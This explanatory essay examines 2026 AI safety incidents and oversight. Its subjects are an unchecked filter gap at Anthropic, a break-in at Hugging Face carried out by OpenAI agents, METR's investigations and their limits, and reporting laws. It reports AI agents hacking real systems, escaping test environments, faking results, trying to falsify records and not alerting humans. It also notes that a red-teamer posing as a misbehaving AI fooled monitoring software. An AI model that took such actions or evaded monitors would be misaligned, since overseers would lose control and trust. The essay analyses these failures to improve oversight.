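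The plan had no way to detect that a protection had failed. A company could regularly send known dangerous requests through every route by which customers reach a model and check that the filters stop them. Doing this weekly would limit a complete failure on one route to about a week. Anthropic's automated attacks on its filters test how hard it is to get past a filter that is running, but not whether every request goes through one.

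The harm the gap could have done depends on how many requests escaped the filters and whether any came from dangerous people. Anthropic's rating implies that the company thought the chance of catastrophe was small. But an earlier Risk Report had given readers a lower estimate of the danger while the protection was incomplete.

Outside examiners had not caught the problem either. METR did not review the two sections on chemical and biological weapons in the February report, and says it lacks expertise in those fields. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, thezvi points out that Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust could have requested an outside review of the August report, but had not done so when the report was published. He would have expected mistakes at least as bad as those Anthropic disclosed, and was surprised that the company had volunteered so many.

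### Does an incident prove poor foresight?

Good planners also have accidents, so a single incident doesn't prove that a company's leaders planned badly. Several of the leading companies have had similar incidents. Anthropic and Meta both said in the weeks after the Hugging Face break-in that their own models had hacked real systems during testing, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). METR has documented 44 cases in which agents from major developers acted against their users' intentions, escaped test environments or faked results, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*.

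Some of these events are also rare enough that ordinary testing would miss them. Anthropic discovered that its models had had unintended internet access on 141,006 occasions during an evaluation, and had hacked real websites in three incidents, according to thezvi. If each incident involved one occasion, that is about one in 47,000. The chance of seeing at least one such incident in a trial of 1,000 runs would have been

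$$1 - \left(1 - \frac{3}{141{,}006}\right)^{1000} \approx 2\%.$$

A careful company could have run that trial, found nothing and reasonably believed the test was safe. But it should still have noticed that the models could reach the internet. Anthropic noticed only when OpenAI's troubles prompted it to review its records.

Hindsight also makes warnings look clearer than they were. Suppose Marta Lind's monitoring software raises 200 alerts a month, and one of them is serious. An employee who dismisses all of them will be right 99.5% of the time, so a single wrong dismissal shows little about their judgement. It shows more about Lind, who should have decided which alerts stop a run automatically and arranged for someone to look for patterns among the rest.

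An incident is therefore much better evidence about preparation than about prediction. OpenAI had suitable monitoring software but wasn't using it, and it received at least three warnings before the break-in. At Anthropic, nobody checked a protection the company considered essential. A leader can fix these failures without knowing what the next accident will be. Ethan Perez, who leads Anthropic's alignment team, wrote that the right response was to act as if the Hugging Face incident had happened to Anthropic, according to Platformer's *The Hugging Face attack was worse than we thought*. A company that does this can learn from a competitor's accident before it has its own.

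Having no known incidents is also weak evidence of good planning, because a company may never have searched its records.

California sued OpenAI on 16 November, alleging that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI* (2026). The state can point to the warnings in May and June, while OpenAI can reply that it had tested the isolation of its systems and that the agents exploited previously unknown flaws. The allegation is unproven, but the lawsuit could force OpenAI to hand over internal records that no voluntary investigation has covered.

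### Who pays the examiners, and who edits them?

METR is funded by donations and raised commitments of about $71 million in the six months to August 2026. AI companies give it free access to their models but don't pay it for its work. It therefore depends less on their money than a commercial auditor does, but it still needs their permission for that access.

| METR's work | What it could see | Main limit |
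|---|---|---|
| Review of Anthropic's February section on research | Extra documents and summaries | Anthropic could veto publication |
| Hugging Face investigation, with Redwood Research | About 1,300 agent transcripts, over six days | Covered only 7–13 July |
| Test of OpenAI's monitoring, with Redwood Research | Three weeks of deep access | Tested the system as it was on 21 July |
| Estimate of Anthropic's pace | Internal data and about 15 interviews | Anthropic could redact anything |

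Anthropic did not use its veto or redact anything in METR's review of the February section. For the November report, METR submitted about 100 pages, which Anthropic cut heavily. METR was free to say how much access it had, that Anthropic had removed material, and whether its conclusions depended on that material. Those rights are valuable because readers at least know that something important is missing.

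Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, called the details commercially sensitive but admitted that the redactions made it harder for others to check METR's work, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). Anthropic's concern about helping competitors is serious, since publishing methods for faster progress would increase the danger that METR was measuring. It is less clear why Anthropic alone should decide which details would reveal such methods, especially when it was about to sell shares. thezvi suggests that Congress subpoena the full report. A government institute with suitable security could also read it and say publicly whether the redactions were justified.

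Three researchers investigated the Hugging Face attack at OpenAI's invitation. They found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged some 70,000 messages and that about 700 had joined in the attack. Their remit did not cover how agents broke into OpenAI's own systems between 13 and 19 July. This gap is even more important, because a company's control over its AI matters most inside its own systems. According to the Institute for Security and Technology's *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening*, METR said explicitly that its review was not a full investigation of the causes.

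The investigators also used GPT-5.6 Sol to help them read the transcripts, and could not rule out that it had misled them. They noticed no lies but were not confident that they would have caught one. Future examiners will face the same difficulty if the records are too long for people to read and the best models for reading them come from the company under investigation.

Cotra, one of the investigators, thought the incident felt "more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover", and that within six months agents might be able to keep a hidden operation running inside an AI company. This is one expert's judgement, and some evidence points the other way. The agents mostly failed when they tried to falsify records of their actions, and some refused to take part in the attack. But hardly any considered alerting a person, and none did, so a company cannot count on its agents to report each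 other.

### What more access will add

Embedded evaluators, whom Anthropic has offered to host permanently, could look at whatever seemed important that week instead of a period the company had chosen. METR has already shown that this can be useful. According to its *June 2026 progress report* (2026), one of its staff spent three weeks inside Anthropic in March acting as a misbehaving AI, and disabled or fooled the monitoring software with modest effort. METR thought current models would find it very hard to do the same, though, because the software did not monitor the researcher's notes and planning. If it had, it would have caught the researcher almost immediately.

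An evaluator inside OpenAI in late May might have heard about the agents' messages and asked why the tests were continuing. That evaluator would have needed a way to reach senior management, and permission to tell someone outside the company if management did nothing. Without those, an evaluator could fail to communicate the problem, just as the team that saw it did. The Decoder reported that METR also wants investigators of serious incidents to be able to run the models involved and analyse their training data.

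Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have promised the White House to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December 2026, according to Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026). The minimum standards for internal controls are not due until 31 January 2027, so the auditors may start work before they have standards to audit against. The commitments are voluntary, and auditors have a reason not to upset the company that hires them. The companies could reduce this problem by appointing auditors for fixed terms and publishing the auditors' conclusions unedited.

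Reporting laws may help less than their short deadlines suggest, because a company can't report an incident it doesn't know about. Since January 2026, California has required companies to report critical safety incidents within 15 days. New York will require reports within 72 hours from 1 January 2027, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). OpenAI's problem was that it didn't know about its role in the break-in. It disclosed the break-in soon after finding out, so it would have met either deadline in July if the clock starts when a company learns of an incident.

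Covino and colleagues think the break-in probably fell below the reporting thresholds in California, New York and Illinois, so the company might not have had to report it at all. Even when an incident must be reported, little more than a summary is required. Covino and colleagues want common rules for reporting incidents that involve models inside a company, including models it never plans to release. Two experts quoted by Common Dreams go further and call for a federal body that can compel documents and testimony. They argue that no existing agency has both the mandate and the expertise to investigate a case like this.

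Illinois will be the first state to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, but not until 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). OpenAI's chief scientist and one of Anthropic's co-founders think AI could be speeding up or improving itself by 2027. If they are right, the first compulsory audits will come after outside checks are needed most.
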